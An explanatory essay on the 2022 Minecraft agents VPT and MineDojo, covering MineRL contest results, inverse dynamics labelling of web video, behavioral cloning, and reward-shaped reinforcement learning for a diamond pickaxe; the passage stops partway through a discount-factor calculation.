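# Pretraining Minecraft agents on internet video in 2022, and what it showed about two routes to general AI

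## Two ways to train a general agent, and why Minecraft tested them

In June 2022, two research teams published agents that play Minecraft, both trained with material that ordinary players had put on the internet. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent on about 70,000 hours of gameplay video and then improved it by trial and error. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from a team led by NVIDIA, used YouTube videos and their transcripts to score an agent's behavior while it practiced.

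Both projects bear on an older disagreement about how to build a general agent, meaning a program that can pursue many goals in many situations. Some researchers favored an RL-first route. They expected general ability to come mainly from putting a learner in a rich environment, rewarding success, and letting it learn the rest through practice, with little or no human data. Others favored a pretraining route, expecting general ability to come mainly from predicting very large amounts of data that people had already produced. Minecraft is difficult for the plain version of either route, which makes the 2022 experiments informative.

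### Basic terms

An agent receives an observation, takes an action, and receives the next observation from its environment. In Minecraft, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the action is a combination of key presses and mouse movement. The agent's policy is the function that maps what it has seen so far to a probability for each possible action, usually written π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t). When the agent faces a tree, a decent policy puts most of the probability on holding down the attack button.

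Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, a number that measures progress towards a goal. If a designer gives an agent one point for collecting its first wooden log, RL makes the actions that led to the point more likely. An agent that never collects a log by chance gets no reward to learn from.

Behavioral cloning needs no reward. It trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took at each moment, by raising log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), the log-probability of the recorded action a_t given the observations so far. Human players facing a tree hold down the attack button, so a cloned policy learns to do the same. However, the method needs a record of which buttons the player pressed.

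Pretraining means training a model to predict a large, general dataset before adapting it to a specific task, such as getting a diamond in Minecraft. The model could, for example, learn to predict what thousands of players do next in their ordinary games. Further training on narrower data or on a reward is called fine-tuning. Behavioral cloning on a broad enough collection of play is also a kind of pretraining, and part of the argument about 2022 is over how broad the collection must be to count.

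### The two camps before 2022

The boldest statement of the RL-first view came from four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that everything people call intelligence, from perception to language, serves the single goal of collecting as much reward as possible. They argued that if the environment is complicated enough, even a simple goal demands many abilities. For example, an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects may, to do this really well, have to recognize pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand how tides move stones, and persuade people to help. Perception, planning and language would then develop as by-products of one goal, already integrated with each other. They also conjectured that a powerful RL agent in a rich environment would develop such abilities in practice.

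Silver and colleagues also explained why they thought data alone would fall short. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience but doesn't tell it how to choose actions. Imitating humans limits an agent to what humans already do. A fixed dataset mostly helps with problems that are already largely solved in the data. For example, recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They conceded that the weak point of reinforcement learning (RL) is speed, and offered no guarantee that an RL agent would learn from a feasible amount of experience.

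Confidence in the pretraining view came from language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that had learned only to predict the next piece of text. The researchers gave it tasks in plain words, sometimes with a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, which matched or beat systems fine-tuned for the test under the same closed-book conditions. It could also unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic. The researchers argued that a large enough body of text implicitly contains a broad range of tasks, so a model that predicts the text well learns to do many of them.

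GPT-3 took no actions in any world, though, and Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". They noted that the training objective weights every word equally, whether or not it matters, and that the model has no experience of video or physical interaction. They also suggested that a useful assistant may be better thought of as something that takes goal-directed actions, and they listed fine-tuning with RL among the remedies.

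So both papers allowed for more ingredients than their slogans suggested. The DeepMind paper accepted that an agent might learn faster by predicting its observations or by watching others. The two camps disagreed about which ingredient would contribute most and which one researchers could eventually leave out.

### What makes Minecraft hard

Minecraft puts the player in a randomly generated world made of blocks. As Fan and colleagues note, the game has no specific reward or fixed storyline. Researchers who want to use RL therefore have to choose a goal, which has usually been obtaining a diamond or a tool made from diamonds.

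Making a diamond pickaxe takes a long chain of steps. The player breaks a tree for logs, turns the logs into planks, and turns the planks into sticks and a crafting table. The player uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone, and then uses the stone to make a better pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, the furnace smelts it into ingots, and the ingots make an iron pickaxe, the first tool that can mine a diamond. A diamond pickaxe then takes three diamonds and two sticks. Players can rarely skip a step, and one who dies or drops the wrong item can lose everything. When Baker and colleagues timed proficient human players, the median player needed about 50 seconds (970 actions) to make a crafting table, 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) to make stone tools, and more than 20 minutes (over 24,000 actions) to make a diamond pickaxe.

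Those action counts are large because the OpenAI team had its agent play as people do, with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 decisions a second. To craft an item, the agent had to open a menu and drag materials into the right slots with the cursor. Earlier Minecraft research had mostly used shortcuts, such as one command that crafts an item or one that keeps attacking until a block breaks. The team chose the human interface because it matches what players do in online videos and because paid players could record data in the unmodified game. This choice made the search problem much harder, which the team illustrated with the first item in the chain.

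Breaking a log takes about three seconds of uninterrupted attack, or 60 consecutive attack actions. Suppose an untrained policy attacks half the time, at random. Even if it already stands facing a tree, its chance of producing 60 attacks in a row is

(1/2)^60 ≈ 8.7 × 10^−19,

or about 9 in 10^19. An agent that kept flipping this coin 20 times a second would wait, on average, more than three billion years for its first log. Now suppose the policy has picked up from human play that people hold the button down, and continues the attack with probability 0.99 at each step. The same sum gives 0.99^60, about 55%. This is a toy calculation, since a real network's successive choices are not independent coin flips. It does show why a modest amount of imitation can matter more than a very large amount of practice: RL can only strengthen behavior that sometimes happens.

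Minecraft also makes the pretraining route difficult, for a different reason. Recordings of human play are plentiful, and Fan and colleagues collected 33 years' worth of narrated YouTube video. But these videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so behavioral cloning cannot use them directly.

### The MineRL diamond competitions

Before 2022, the main public measure of progress was the MineRL contest, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Agents had to obtain one diamond within 15 minutes of game time. The organizers wanted methods that learn from little practice, so they capped training at 8 million frames, roughly 110 hours of play, and supplied human demonstrations to compensate. Unlike YouTube videos, these demonstrations included the players' actions. Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) report over 60 million pairs of game states and actions in *The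 MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*.

An agent scored points the first time it obtained each item in an episode. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) lists the rewards, including 1 point for a log, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. The maximum score was 1,571. An agent that got as far as the stone pickaxe and furnace in every episode, but no further, would have averaged 99.

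| Contest | Best score | How the winners trained | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | RL with human demonstrations | None |
| 2020 | 39.55 | RL and imitation, one policy per stage | None |
| 2021, research track | 76.97 | RL and imitation, one policy per sub-task | None |
| 2021, introductory track | 645.55 | RL with hand-designed actions and rewards | 21 in 100 episodes |

The first contest came close to comparing the two routes. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the second-placed team trained entirely on human demonstrations, with no practice in the game, and scored 42.41. The third-placed team first trained its models to predict human actions, then refined them with RL, and scored 40.80. A team that used RL with no human data came ninth with 7.87. The teams' designs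 also differed, so the gaps can't be attributed to the data alone. But the scores suggest that human examples helped a lot when practice was tightly limited, and that adding RL to them did not automatically improve results. The winning team mixed demonstrations into RL throughout training, and its agent got as far as the penultimate prerequisite for a diamond.

In 2020 the organizers scrambled the meaning of the agent's actions and inventory readings so teams could not write Minecraft knowledge into their programs. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that Rainbow, a standard RL algorithm supplied as a baseline, averaged 0.42 points, less than one log per episode. A baseline that also learned from demonstrations averaged 2.94. The paper lists a team in first place with 72.51, but the organizers later disqualified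 it for breaking the rules, so the best valid score was 39.55.

The first diamonds came in 2021, in a new track without the restrictions. The winning team there gave its agent 20 useful actions designed by hand, blocked some of them when they made no sense, wrote a more detailed reward, and trained with RL over 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the research track's limit. The same team's research track agent, trained only by imitation, scored 22.97. Kanervisto and colleagues attribute much of the difference to rare but essential steps. An agent has to craft a wooden pickaxe only once per episode, and only after placing a crafting table and turning to face it, so RL has few examples to learn from, while a programmer can write the step in a line or two. RL could therefore reach diamonds in Minecraft before 2022 without a human dataset, if people first made the search much smaller.

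One research-track team fine-tuned GPT-2, the text model that preceded GPT-3, to predict the actions of expert players. Their entry finished with 14.35 points, far behind the winner, but the team found that the pretrained model learned faster and scored higher than similar networks trained from scratch.

### AlphaGo and AlphaStar

DeepMind had already used imitation followed by RL to train two of its best-known systems. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go. A network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games played on an online server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games it had not seen. The researchers then copied its weights into a second network and used RL to improve that network through play against earlier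 versions of itself.

The two update rules look nearly the same. In the imitation stage, the weights σ move in the direction

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ,

where a is the move a human made in position s. In the RL stage the rule is

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ,

where a is now the program's own move and z is +1 if it went on to win the game and −1 if it lost. Imitation makes every recorded human move more likely. RL makes the program's own moves more likely when they belong to a won game and less likely when they belong to a lost one. After this stage the network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated.

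The finished AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations of the game. The imitation network worked better than the RL network as a source of candidate moves for this search, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because the imitation network kept the variety of promising moves that humans consider, while RL narrowed it toward a single best move.

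AlphaStar repeated the pattern in the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the network first learned to predict each action in a public set of human replays, and RL then trained it to win against a changing mixture of opponents. DeepMind (2019) reported in January that imitation alone had produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. In October it announced that the final system ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server (DeepMind, 2019).

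Both systems depended on records that include the players' actions. A Go game is written down as a list of moves, and a StarCraft replay stores the players' commands, so the labels for behavioral cloning are already there. Baker and colleagues call such cases "rare settings". Many people browse websites, edit photographs and book flights, but no large common archive records their clicks and keystrokes. Paying people to produce one is slow and expensive. Even the MineRL dataset's 60 million frames, at 20 frames a second, come to only about 830 hours. Until 2022, researchers in domains without action records usually collected a small set of demonstrations or relied on RL from scratch. The VPT team instead used a model to infer the missing actions from the video.

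DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, dropped the human games, learned from self-play alone and became stronger than its predecessor. In Go, at least, imitation was a useful start that a better RL system didn't need. But RL is easier in Go because the game has exact rules, a clear winner and simulation that takes little compute, and Minecraft has much less of these advantages.

### Three readings of the 2022 results

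People who look at this history can understand the Minecraft agents in at least three ways, and each leads to different expectations about experiments.

On the absorption reading, pretraining became the first stage of agent training and RL remained a later stage. Each does a job the other does badly. Pretraining makes useful behavior likely enough to occur, and RL improves that behavior towards a goal, past the level of the people in the data. If this is right, an agent trained with both stages should get clearly further than an agent trained with only one. RL from a random start should stall early, and a model that only imitates should level off well below what it could reach with RL added. Later successful agents should also keep both stages.

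On the displacement reading, one route made the other unnecessary, and there are two versions of it. If predicting human data is enough, an agent built on a pretrained model should make diamond tools with no reward training. If better RL is enough, as in AlphaGo Zero, an agent that has never seen a human play should learn to make them by practice. Either result would count heavily against absorption, provided the agent's actions and training budget were comparable to the VPT agent's. The 2021 contest showed how much an easier set of actions can help, so an agent that crafts with a single command has not solved the problem that the VPT agent faced with a mouse.

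According to the continuity reading, imitation followed by RL was already standard, and the 2022 work changed only the source and scale of the data. There is some support for this in MineRL, whose organizers dropped their imitation-only track in 2021 because participants tended to combine imitation with RL anyway. The continuity and absorption readings predict much the same results when researchers remove a training stage, so such experiments cannot distinguish them, and both could be true. Experiments that vary the data are more informative. If only source and scale changed, an hour of video with inferred actions should train an agent about as well as an hour with recorded ones, and ability should rise with the number of hours. A cloned Minecraft policy should also be a good starting point for the game it was trained on, as AlphaGo's imitation network was. The continuity reading would be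 harder to defend if broad video pretraining gave agents something those earlier systems lacked, such as skills that carry over to new goals or other games.

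## How Video PreTraining learned to play from unlabeled video

When OpenAI announced VPT in June 2022, it pointed out that the "action labels" for a language model are simply the next words in a sentence, so the text already contains them. Gameplay video lacks such labels because it doesn't record the player's key presses and mouse movements.

Baker and colleagues used two networks to learn from video that came with no record of the players' actions. The first, an inverse dynamics model (IDM), learned from a small set of recordings with known key presses to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The team then ran the IDM on online video and treated its guesses, called pseudo-labels, as recorded actions. The second network, the policy, learned by behavioral cloning to predict those actions from past frames alone.

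### A forerunner from 2018

The two-network idea was four years old. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, began with an agent that acts at random and records what happens. From these records the agent learns an inverse model,

p(a_t | s_t, s_{t+1}),

which is the probability that action a_t was the one that turned state s_t into state s_{t+1}. The agent then watches an expert's sequence of states, fills in the most likely action at each step, and clones the result. The three researchers mentioned YouTube tutorials as the kind of material such a method could open up.

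They tested it on four simulated control tasks, averaging 20 runs of each experiment. Unlike the methods it was compared with, it had no access to the expert's actions. It still equaled the expert at balancing a pole on a cart, and it came close to GAIL, a leading imitation method, at making an ant run. On MountainCar it did worse than the other methods. GAIL and one other method needed at least 40 times as much practice to reach the same performance.

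These tasks were far simpler than Minecraft. The agent received a list of numbers describing its situation (111 for the ant) instead of a picture, and the experts were programs trained by RL. Random movement was also enough to teach the agent what its actions do. In Minecraft, an agent pressing buttons at random will almost never break a log, let alone use a furnace, so its inverse model would never learn what those actions look like on screen.

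Torabi and colleagues' partial answer was to let the improved policy collect new data, retrain the inverse model on it, and repeat. Baker and colleagues argued that this loop can stall because, for example, the agent would have to smelt something itself before the model could label footage of smelting. They instead paid people to play, since human players reach most of the situations that matter, and trained the inverse model only once.

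*Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, a 2019 survey by the same three researchers, already gave inverse dynamics models (IDMs) their own heading. *Learning to Drive by Watching YouTube Videos*, another project from 2022, trained an IDM on a little labeled data and used it to label online footage, as VPT did. The continuity reading is therefore right about VPT's components, though VPT took its labels from a new source and used far more video than earlier work of this kind.

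### Collecting and cleaning the video

The team searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and dropped videos whose titles or descriptions contained words like "timelapse", "multiplayer" or the name of a game console. This left about 270,000 hours of video, much of it still a poor match for the game the agent would play. Some videos had a webcam picture or channel logo covering part of the screen, and others showed creative mode, in which players don't have to gather materials.

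To find the usable parts, the team paid five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a cent per image to sort 8,800 video frames. The workers marked each frame as clean survival play, survival play with something laid over it, or neither. The labeling cost about $320. The team then trained a standard classifier on the labels, using image features from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model, and ran it on the videos at three frames a second. They kept videos in which at least 80% of frames were clean and cut out the clean stretches that lasted five seconds or more. That came to about 70,000 hours, or eight years of continuous play.

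Filtering the video helped a good deal. The paper's *Supplementary Information* compares two small policies trained with the same amount of computing, one on 14,785 hours of unfiltered early-game video and the other on 2,094 hours of filtered video, about a seventh as much. The policy trained on filtered video made about ten times as many crafting tables and also made some wooden tools, which the other never did. Baker and colleagues thought that a large enough model with enough data and computing could probably handle the unfiltered video too.

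### The inverse dynamics model

To get recordings with known actions, the team hired players through the freelancing site Upwork at $20 an hour. They played a modified version of Minecraft that saved the video together with every key press and mouse movement. Most of the time their only instruction was to play survival mode as they normally would. The team trained the IDM on 1,962 hours of these recordings, including some sessions in which players collected as much wood as they could.

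Training the IDM means choosing its weights φ to minimize

Σ_t −log p_φ(a_t | o_1, …, o_T),

where o_1, …, o_T are all the frames in a clip and a_t is the recorded action at time t. A policy has to make do with o_1, …, o_t, the frames up to the present, because an agent in the middle of a game has no future frames to look at.

A player standing in front of a tree might attack it, turn away, or open the inventory to check for tools. A policy has to infer which of these the player intends, while the IDM can use the next frame to identify the action. If the inventory window now covers the screen, the player pressed E. If the whole scene has shifted to the left, the player moved the mouse to the right.

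In the notation of information theory, where H stands for uncertainty,

H(a_t | o_1, …, o_T) ≤ H(a_t | o_1, …, o_t).

Extra frames can't increase the uncertainty about an action, and here they usually reduce it a lot. The inequality limits how accurate each model can become, but it doesn't establish that the IDM will reach its limit with less data, which the project depended on. Baker and colleagues expected that it would because a game's mechanics are much simpler than the range of things people do in it. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) calls this a partial explanation that earlier work had only hypothesized, and argues more precisely that the true inverse model is less complex and less random than the true policy.

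The IDM has about 0.5 billion weights. It takes in 128 frames at once, or 6.4 seconds of play, and predicts the action at each one. Its first layer combines each frame with the two before it and the two after it, and later layers can connect any frame to any other. When the researchers restricted those later connections to a few neighboring frames, the model did about as well, but removing them entirely made it clearly worse. The evidence for an action evidently lies close to it in time, which is consistent with the IDM learning the mechanics of the game and not the player's plans. Predictions near the end of a clip have few later frames to draw on, so when labeling the web videos the team moved the 128-frame window forward 64 frames at a time and kept only the middle 64 predictions.

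On contractor recordings held back from training, the IDM got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in players' mouse movements (an R² of 0.97). The team also trained a cloning model on the same recordings and found the IDM about 100 times more data-efficient. A cloning model has the harder task however well it is built, because even a perfect model of human players could not foresee which of several reasonable things a player will do next.

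These scores come from footage of contractors, who all played one version of the game with fixed graphics settings. Nobody could measure the IDM's accuracy on the web videos, because no record exists of the players' key presses. The team varied the color, brightness and angle of the training clips, a standard way to prepare a model for footage that looks different. But the only real check on the pseudo-labels was whether a policy trained on them could play.

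### The policy and its controls

The policy learned by ordinary behavioral cloning, with the IDM's output in place of recorded actions. For each clip, training adjusts the policy's weights θ to minimize

Σ_t −log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), where a_t ~ p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_T).

In the right-hand part, the label a_t comes from the IDM, which has seen the whole clip. The left-hand part trains the policy to predict that label from the past alone. The policy never plays the game during this stage, so it can't get stuck for lack of exploration.

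The policy network is nearly the same as the IDM, but without the connections to future frames. It also has 0.5 billion weights. The team trained it for 30 passes over the data, which took about nine days on 720 V100 graphics processors. Training the IDM had taken four days on 32 of the newer A100 processors.

Both networks receive the game as 128 × 128 pixel images, the lowest resolution at which the team could still make out the menus. The agent gets only this shrunken version of what a player would see, without coordinates or a list of its possessions.

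The design of the output took more thought. The agent has 20 buttons, each on or off, and a mouse that moves along two axes. The simplest approach is to predict each button separately, but this misrepresents people whose choices go together. Baker and colleagues give the example of a situation in which half of players move forward and attack while the other half move left and drop an item. A model that treats the four buttons as independent can do no better than press each with probability 1/2. It then produces one of the two human combinations only

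2 × (1/2)^4 = 1/8

of the time, and does something no player did in the remaining 7/8.

Giving every combination its own probability fixes the problem but is far too expensive. With 11 possible mouse movements on each axis there are 2^20 × 11^2, or more than 100 million, combinations, and the last layer alone would need about 500 billion weights. The team cut the number by ruling out pointless combinations, such as forward together with back, and by moving the details of mouse movement to a separate output. The main output chooses among

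3^3 × 10 × 2^4 × 2 + 1 = 8,641

options. The factor 3^3 covers forward, back or neither, left, right or neither, and sprint, sneak or neither. The 10 stands for the nine item slots at the bottom of the screen, or none of them. The 2^4 covers attack, use, drop and jump, the final 2 is whether the mouse moves at all, and the added 1 is the inventory key, which the agent can only press by itself. (The paper prints the total as 8,461, with two digits swapped. The documentation of a later toolkit with the same design, CraftJarvis' *General Information*, has 8,641.)

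If the main output includes a mouse movement, a second output picks one of 11 × 11 = 121 directions and distances. The steps between them are uneven. To convert a movement x along one axis, the team used

F(x) = sgn(x) · V · log(1 + μ|x|/V) / log(1 + μ),

with μ = 10 and a maximum movement V = 10, and then divided the result into 11 equal bins. A movement a tenth as large as the maximum already lands 29% of the way along the new scale. Small movements therefore get finer steps, which the agent needs for dragging an item into a crafting slot, while turning around to look for trees can be rougher.

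Human players press nothing 35% of the time, because they are waiting, thinking or away from the keyboard. Early versions of the cloned policy unexpectedly did nothing far more often, sometimes more than 95% of the time. The team deleted the idle frames from the training data, but policies that predicted each button separately still idled. Most buttons are off at any given moment, so predicting each one independently often results in all of them being off.

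### What the pretrained policy could do

The team tested the policy in new survival worlds for an hour (72,000 actions) at a time and averaged the results over 2,500 games. It chopped down trees, made the logs into planks, and sometimes made the planks into a crafting table. It also swam, hunted and ate animals, made dye from flowers, took items from village chests, and climbed by "pillar jumping", in which a player repeatedly jumps and places a block underfoot. An agent trained with RL from a random start, using the same controls, never learned even to collect logs reliably.

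The policy made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the human contractors, and it never made a tool.

If predicting human data were enough, as one version of the displacement reading holds, this policy should have gone much further. But the experiment is an imperfect test of that claim because nobody had given the policy a goal. It imitated whatever players in its videos tended to do, and many of those players were well past needing a first crafting table. A policy that never makes a pickaxe might lack the ability, or it might have the ability and rarely use it.

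### Fine-tuning on narrower recordings

The team's next experiment helps to separate the two. They continued behavioral cloning on two smaller datasets, both covering the first minutes of a new game. One was roughly 3,000 hours of the web videos, chosen by phrases such as "new world" or "episode 1" in the description. For the other, contractors started in a fresh world and had ten minutes to build a simple house. Many spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools.

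| | Early-game web videos | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | About 3,000 | About 420 |
| Actions | Inferred by the IDM | Recorded |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| Planks | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| All crafting | 5.5 times as much | 59 times as much |
| Tools | None | Wooden and stone |

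The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so this round of fine-tuning used no new data. It made the policy's existing behaviors more frequent but added no new skills.

The house-building recordings had a much larger effect, which may be because they had true action labels, came from the same version of the game that the team used for testing, and included a lot of toolmaking in a short time. A 213-fold increase from a base of 0.19 implies about 40 crafting tables an hour, when a player needs only one or two. The fine-tuned policy had learned to make tables repeatedly, so the rate is a poor measure of how much better it had become at Minecraft. The stone tools are better evidence, because making them requires a long sequence of steps.

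To test whether the 420 hours of house-building could have taught all this without the web videos, Baker and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to an untrained network and to copies of the policy saved at different points in pretraining. The untrained network did far worse. Results after fine-tuning kept improving throughout pretraining, even though the policy's play before fine-tuning stopped improving about a third of the way through. The later part of pretraining therefore taught the network something that did not show in its play until it was fine-tuned on a little focused data.

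That supports the absorption reading, in which pretraining is a first stage whose value appears later. It also shows that the later stage doesn't have to be RL, at least for getting as far as making stone tools.

### More video and larger networks

The project's main hypothesis was that contractor recordings are more useful for training an inverse dynamics model than for training a policy directly. To test it, the team trained policies on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of data. Policies trained on more data collected more logs, mined more and crafted more, but those trained on 5,000 hours or less made no crafting tables. The team then fine-tuned the policies on the house-building recordings. After that, the policy pretrained on the full dataset made crafting tables and wooden tools orders of magnitude more often than policies with little pretraining, and it was the only one to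 make stone tools.

The trend is convincing evidence that the whole pipeline beats cloning the contractors directly. It is less useful for working out why, because Baker and colleagues changed several things as the hours of training data increased. Policies trained on up to 1,000 hours learned from contractors' play with recorded actions, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more learned from web videos with inferred actions. All had 71 million weights except the last, which had 0.5 billion, so the stone tools may be partly due to the larger network.

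Ability rose with the hours of training data, as the continuity reading predicted. The experiment doesn't settle whether an hour of data with inferred actions is as useful as an hour with recorded ones, because no two policies were trained on the same amount of data with different kinds of label.

The team compared policies with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million weights. The largest was the best at predicting actions in web videos it hadn't trained on, as experience with language models would suggest. Surprisingly, before fine-tuning, the smallest played best and even made a few wooden tools. After fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, the largest played best and the smallest worst.

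The researchers suspect that the larger networks had adapted too closely to the look of web video, which differs from the clean image in the test environment. The larger networks were worse than the smallest at predicting the contractors' actions before fine-tuning, but became better after only a few steps of it. These results fit the explanation, although the team called its investigation inconclusive. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the largest network had trained for 30 passes over the data and the others for 15.

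Within a single training run, the main policy's error on web video fell steadily, while its error on contractor recordings began to rise after seven passes through the training data. A researcher relying on the contractor error would have stopped training then, but the policy's play did not get worse afterward, and its results after fine-tuning kept improving. Baker and colleagues wrote that prediction error did not consistently track performance in the game, and that this often slowed them down. The finding is awkward for the pretraining route because much of pretraining's appeal in language was that lower prediction error reliably went with greater ability.

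The team also trained each model only once, because of the expense. Their averages over thousands of games show how much a policy's results vary between games, but not how much they would change if the model were retrained from another random start. The team argued that such differences tend to be small in deep learning and that trends across many models offer some protection. That argument is reasonable for the broad effect of adding data, but much weaker for the ranking of three network sizes with one run each.

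### What the labels cost

OpenAI spent about $160,000 on contractors for the whole project, including some for recordings it lost to software bugs or made for ideas it later dropped. The 4,500 hours used for the published results cost about $90,000, including about $40,000 for the IDM's training data and about $8,000 for the house-building recordings. At the same hourly rate, recording 70,000 hours of play would have cost $1.4 million before fees.

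A further experiment suggested that the IDM needed much less contractor data. The researchers trained several IDMs on different amounts of this data, had each label the early-game videos, and trained a new policy on each set of labels. When the IDM had less than 10 hours of data, the policy crafted nothing. At 50 hours the policy began to make crafting tables, and beyond 100 hours it improved little or not at all. The team concluded that 100 hours of play, which costs $2,000, would probably have been enough for most of its results.

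They did not rerun the full 70,000-hour training with such an IDM, so the $2,000 is an extrapolation from a smaller test. That test measured only early skills, and an IDM trained on 100 hours of play may have had too few examples of rarer activities, such as smelting, to label them well. The figure also excludes the house-building data and the computing, which came to about 155,000 processor-hours for the main policy alone. Still, the experiment answers the most obvious practical objection to the method, that somebody has to label the data, by showing that a few weeks of one person's paid play can train an IDM to label far more video.

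### Steering the policy with captions

A policy that plays like an average YouTube player isn't much use to someone who wants a particular task done, so the team tried to use captions as instructions. Players often say what they are about to do, and about 17,000 hours of the web videos had closed captions. The team cut these videos into 30-second pieces, used an OpenAI text model to turn the words spoken in and around each piece into a list of 4,096 numbers, and fed these numbers to the mid-sized policy along with the images. After four more passes of training, they gave the policy sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds" and watched it play 1,000 five-minute games for each.

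Some of the sentences changed the agent's behavior. When given "I'm going to explore" or "I'm going to find water", it traveled significantly farther from its starting point. When told to collect seeds, wood or dirt, it collected more of that item. But the team could not get it to pick flowers or hunt animals, and the researchers watching the videos saw no sign that "I'm going to make a house" led to more building. In a separate test, they opened a crafting window, supplied materials and named an item to make, but the instruction made no significant difference. An agent told to make a wooden pickaxe would often make a stone one if it had the materials, as players usually do.

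The researchers judged the steering "too weak to be practically useful", though they expected more data and computing power to improve it. Outside researchers later used the released model to build STEVE-1, an agent they could steer much better. In the 2022 project, rewarding the policy for reaching a goal was more effective than steering it towards one.

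## Reinforcement learning with and without the pretrained policy

Baker and colleagues set the RL agents the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of arriving in a new world. Ten minutes allows 12,000 actions, at most half the number the median human player needed. An agent that died dropped everything it was carrying and continued from near its starting point, as a human player would.

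The researchers trained agents on this task under four conditions. The first agent started with random weights, so it had no knowledge of the game. The second started from the pretrained policy. The third started from the "early-game model", which was the pretrained policy after extra behavioral cloning on the first five minutes of videos about new worlds. The fourth also started from the early-game model, but trained without a penalty that otherwise kept the agent close to its original behavior. To save compute, the team used the network with 248 million weights instead of the one with 0.5 billion.

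### Rewards for each item on the way

The team rewarded every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, because no agent would ever have earned a reward for the pickaxe alone by chance. They chose the items by working backward from the pickaxe through everything it requires, down to logs. They then added coal, torches and a few spare logs, which they expected to be useful.

| Tier | Items and quantities rewarded | Points for each full quantity | Tier total |
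|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestone, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 1 | 8 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 | 4 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 | 12 |
| Diamond | 3 diamonds, 1 diamond pickaxe | 8 | 16 |

Each plank earns 1/20 of a point and each block of iron ore 4/3, so the agent gets as much for 20 planks as for one crafting table. Otherwise it might have learned to pile up planks instead of making the table. An agent that collects everything in the table scores

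8 + 4 + 12 + 16 = 40.

Higher scores are possible because the team set no limit on diamonds or diamond pickaxes, to keep the agent mining after its first success.

A diamond is worth about 21 times as much as a log on this scale, which is much flatter than the one in the MineRL contests, where the ratio was 1,024. A score of 20 is therefore much more than twice as hard to reach as a score of 10, and the averages below are easier to understand as positions in the table than as amounts of skill.

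Even with all these steps, the agent could go a long time without a reward. Human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The rewards can also encourage poor choices. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down, but this leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs a table to make the stone pickaxe. An experienced player takes a few seconds to pick up the table first.

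### How the policy learned from reward

The team used an RL algorithm called phasic policy gradient (PPG), which builds on a very common one, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The basic idea is the same as in AlphaGo's RL stage: make an action more likely if things went well afterward. AlphaGo's update depended on whether the program won the game. In PPO, the weights move in the direction

Δθ ∝ Â_t · ∂ log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) / ∂θ,

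where Â_t estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, an extra output of the network that predicts future reward. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one round of training, by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20%.

PPG adds a second phase after each round of ordinary PPO updates, which use each piece of experience once. In this phase, the algorithm trains on the same experience several more times to improve the value function while keeping the policy's behavior steady. The policy and value function share most of the network, so improving the value function can also improve the features the policy uses.

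Pretraining had not produced a value function, because the videos contained no rewards to predict. The team added one and initialized its weights to zero. Random weights would have made its first predictions arbitrary, and starting from zero appeared to prevent destructive updates early in training.

The algorithm also discounts later rewards, by a factor of 0.999 per action. A reward 1,000 actions away, or 50 seconds, counts for about 37% of its value. A diamond 10,000 actions away counts for

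0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

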